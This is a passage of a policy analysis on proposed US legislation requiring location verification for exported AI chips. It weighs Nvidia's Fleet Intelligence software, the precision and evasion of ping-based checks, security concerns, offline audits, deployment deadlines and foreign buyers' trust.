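Before the bill appeared, Nvidia had said publicly that it could not track its products after sale. By May 19, 2025, according to AI Frontiers, it had acknowledged that a system that sends "limited telemetry," including a chip's location, would be technically feasible to develop. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, treats this admission as settling the question of feasibility. The concession is important, but telemetry is information that a machine reports about itself, so a feasible system could still be easy for the machine's owner to deceive.

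Foster says that Nvidia went further in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when technical safeguards came up in discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this." Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that they never put it in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Foster has an interest in the answer because he cosponsors the bill, but his account is plausible given what Nvidia has done since.

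In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, opt-in software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia thereby conceded that it can help willing customers show where their chips are, but not that the software would catch unwilling ones. The company would not tell Reuters whether the software could prevent smuggling, Newsroom America reported.

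On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" providers (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence software so that they could verify their chips' location for BIS audits. The software estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

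Nvidia gave no start date and didn't say which chips the requirement covers. The software relies on attestation that Nvidia supports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). If so, older chips such as the H100 would lack it. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs, fewer than the 140,000 or so that Grunewald and Fist think smugglers brought into China in 2024 alone. The owners of the covered GPUs have all joined voluntarily so far, which smugglers are unlikely to do.

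### Precision

Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy argues in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, that real-time tracking is "simply not feasible at scale" because it would need vast infrastructure, reliable cooperation between countries and intensive verification. But the think tanks had proposed only periodic checks, perhaps monthly.

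Hoefer's other complaint, that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what, is harder to answer. A GPU in a Singapore server could be running cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. BIS's new rule on remote access requires distinguishing these two cases. A more precise location would not help with that, and a regulator would need customer records instead.

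Tim Fist, one of the proposers, had made a more modest claim, telling Reuters that the method would give a general, country-level location, which was still far more than BIS had. The agency could then separate chips that had very likely not been smuggled from those that deserved investigation. This answers Hoefer on physical smuggling but not on remote use.

According to Voltgrid News, CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, too coarse to tell nearby data centers apart. Even that requires excellent conditions, because a signal at fiber speed covers 32 km and back in 0.32 ms, and detours, queues and signing could add no more than that in delay the landmark couldn't subtract. CSET's estimate is considerably more optimistic than the CAIS Action Fund's 50 miles or the Foundation for American Innovation's median of about 60. The differences would hardly matter in Kuala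 Lumpur but could decide whether the method is useful in Taipei.

### Evasion

CSET also warns that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place, but its researchers still support the method. Feldgoise told Tavenner that enforcement can't stop all smuggling and should aim to detect and disrupt large rings. A location check would help by producing leads and forcing smugglers to spend money evading it, though Feldgoise added that nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter.

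Congress sometimes claims more for the technology. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said that any chip leaving the United States should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to." A ping can identify the country only if the chip replies, its key is secure and the reply is fast enough.

In a legal critique, Shao objects to the bill's ambiguous language and lack of enforcement mechanisms, and suggests changes to both the technical and the enforcement provisions. The Congressional Budget Office seems to expect little extra enforcement. It predicts that the Act would lead to penalties for very few additional people and companies, and its list of work for the ten new employees does not include investigating chips that fail a location check. The committee's version may therefore require location checks without giving BIS the staff to follow up on failures.

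### Security risks to customers

Nvidia's strongest public objection was to kill switches and backdoors. In the summer of 2025, after the Chinese authorities had raised questions about the security of its processors, the company said that its chips contained neither and explained why it thought both were a bad idea. Transformer notes that neither the Chip Security Act nor a timed location check requires kill switches or backdoors.

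Other critics have compared location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal to mandate a backdoor into encrypted communications. The comparison is weak for a ping, which gives nobody access to the data on the chip. Supporters respond that iPhones have location features and that owners can disable a stolen phone remotely. That example is also weak, because an iPhone's owner wants to be able to find the phone, whereas a location check informs a regulator.

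Burga told Semiconductor Engineering that verification "doesn't really add a new attack surface," meaning a new way for an attacker to get in. Burga called geofencing "a very different thing," because whoever could shut chips down might do so unilaterally, or an outsider might gain control of the function. The distinction is sound, but the first claim is slightly too strong. The chip would need new code to answer messages from outside the data center, and that code could contain bugs. Under the unsigned plan, the owner would also have to open the firewall to the landmarks. Still, a small program that only signs a number should be much easier to secure than one that can turn off a chip.

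The draft bill appears to take this concern into account. According to CSIS, it prohibits features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. Nvidia's objection would apply much more directly to Foster's next bill, since a chip that needs a license to operate must contain a mechanism that stops it from working without one.

### Chips kept offline

Some data centers have no internet connection, often because their owners handle sensitive information. Chips there can't respond to pings from landmark servers, so a regulator that treated a missing response as a sign of smuggling would suspect all of these data centers. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill allows periodic on-site audits instead, which would protect such owners.

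This solves the honest owner's problem, but others could exploit it. Laiba Rehman, a blogger who supports stricter controls and claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. An owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment in or out beforehand. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or come at very short notice, as nuclear inspections do. A scheduled audit could easily have missed the diversion of the 2,400 H100s that stopped in Malaysia.

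The committee's text doesn't appear to reserve audits for offline data centers, so Commerce could accept audits for online ones too. A chipmaker that preferred not to write new firmware might lobby for that. CSET's researchers, by contrast, concluded that the most effective approach would probably be a ping system supplemented by small numbers of physical inspections, according to the center's *Export Controls*. Inspectors could then concentrate on offline sites and on chips with suspicious results.

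### Time to deploy

Some critics called the original bill's 180-day deadline unrealistic because major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. Supporters such as Petrie reply that a ping check needs only a firmware update, not a new architecture. According to an IAPS estimate cited by Transformer, a systematic rollout could take as little as six months. The original deadline was therefore about as long as the proposers' best case, leaving no extra time for testing or slow customers.

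In July 2025, two trade associations, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, and TechNet, which represents technology companies, were among the groups that wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They called for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," according to Newsroom America.

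The association's word "untested" is largely accurate, because nobody has published results from thousands of AI chips in many countries, or from a trial in which the owner tried to cheat. "Infeasible" is much harder to defend, at least for honest customers, because Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence three months before the association made its statement. That announcement came about seven months after Cotton introduced the bill, which suggests that a company can develop location software fairly quickly, though Nvidia may have started earlier and a tool for willing customers is easier to build.

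The CAIS Action Fund complains of a catch-22 in which the trade associations want the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" before the Act takes effect, but oppose the deployment that would make this possible. The complaint is justified, but Nvidia could take a middle course by using the GPUs already in Fleet Intelligence to measure how often chips at known locations fail a timed check, and publishing the results by country. This would provide the failure rate that IAPS could only guess at from its trials with ordinary ping times, though it would not show how well the check works against smugglers.

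The committee settled on a one-year deadline. If Congress passes the defense bill with that deadline in December 2026, Commerce will have until about the end of 2027 to require a chip security mechanism. Rehman thinks this is far too long and would like Commerce to move sooner, which the bill allows.

### Trust abroad

The remaining objection is that foreign customers might stop buying American chips if they thought the US government was watching them. For this reason, Transformer reports, Nvidia sees tracking and backdoors as the same problem. CSIS also warns that buyers could turn to chips from other countries. Engineers can't settle this dispute, because customers may distrust a feature even if it is harmless.

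In July 2025, the White House told the government in its AI Action Plan to explore location verification. China responded around the end of that month by summoning Nvidia's representatives to discuss US efforts on location tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, as Bloomberg reported in *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). China has become much less important to Nvidia's sales. It provided $17 billion of revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Nvidia now tells investors not to expect any, though it still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there last quarter, according to Faisal.

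Buyers in Southeast Asia and the Gulf matter more to the argument. Burga replies that location checks would let the United States sell more chips to countries it only partly trusts. Huawei, the most likely alternative supplier, was still far behind American companies in quality and scale when Transformer examined the bill in 2025. A government that dislikes the check might therefore accept it for now but would have more reason to support a competitor later.

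There is little evidence of what buyers think. One of the few people in the trade to comment publicly is Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company that resells Nvidia hardware and has a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin told Martin, for *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), that the new license rules were holding up honest Malaysian customers and could end up "vilifying an entire region." But he said the company would promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that would help those customers get approval. Burga had proposed this bargain, although a reseller waiting for export licenses has more reason to accept it than a foreign government does.
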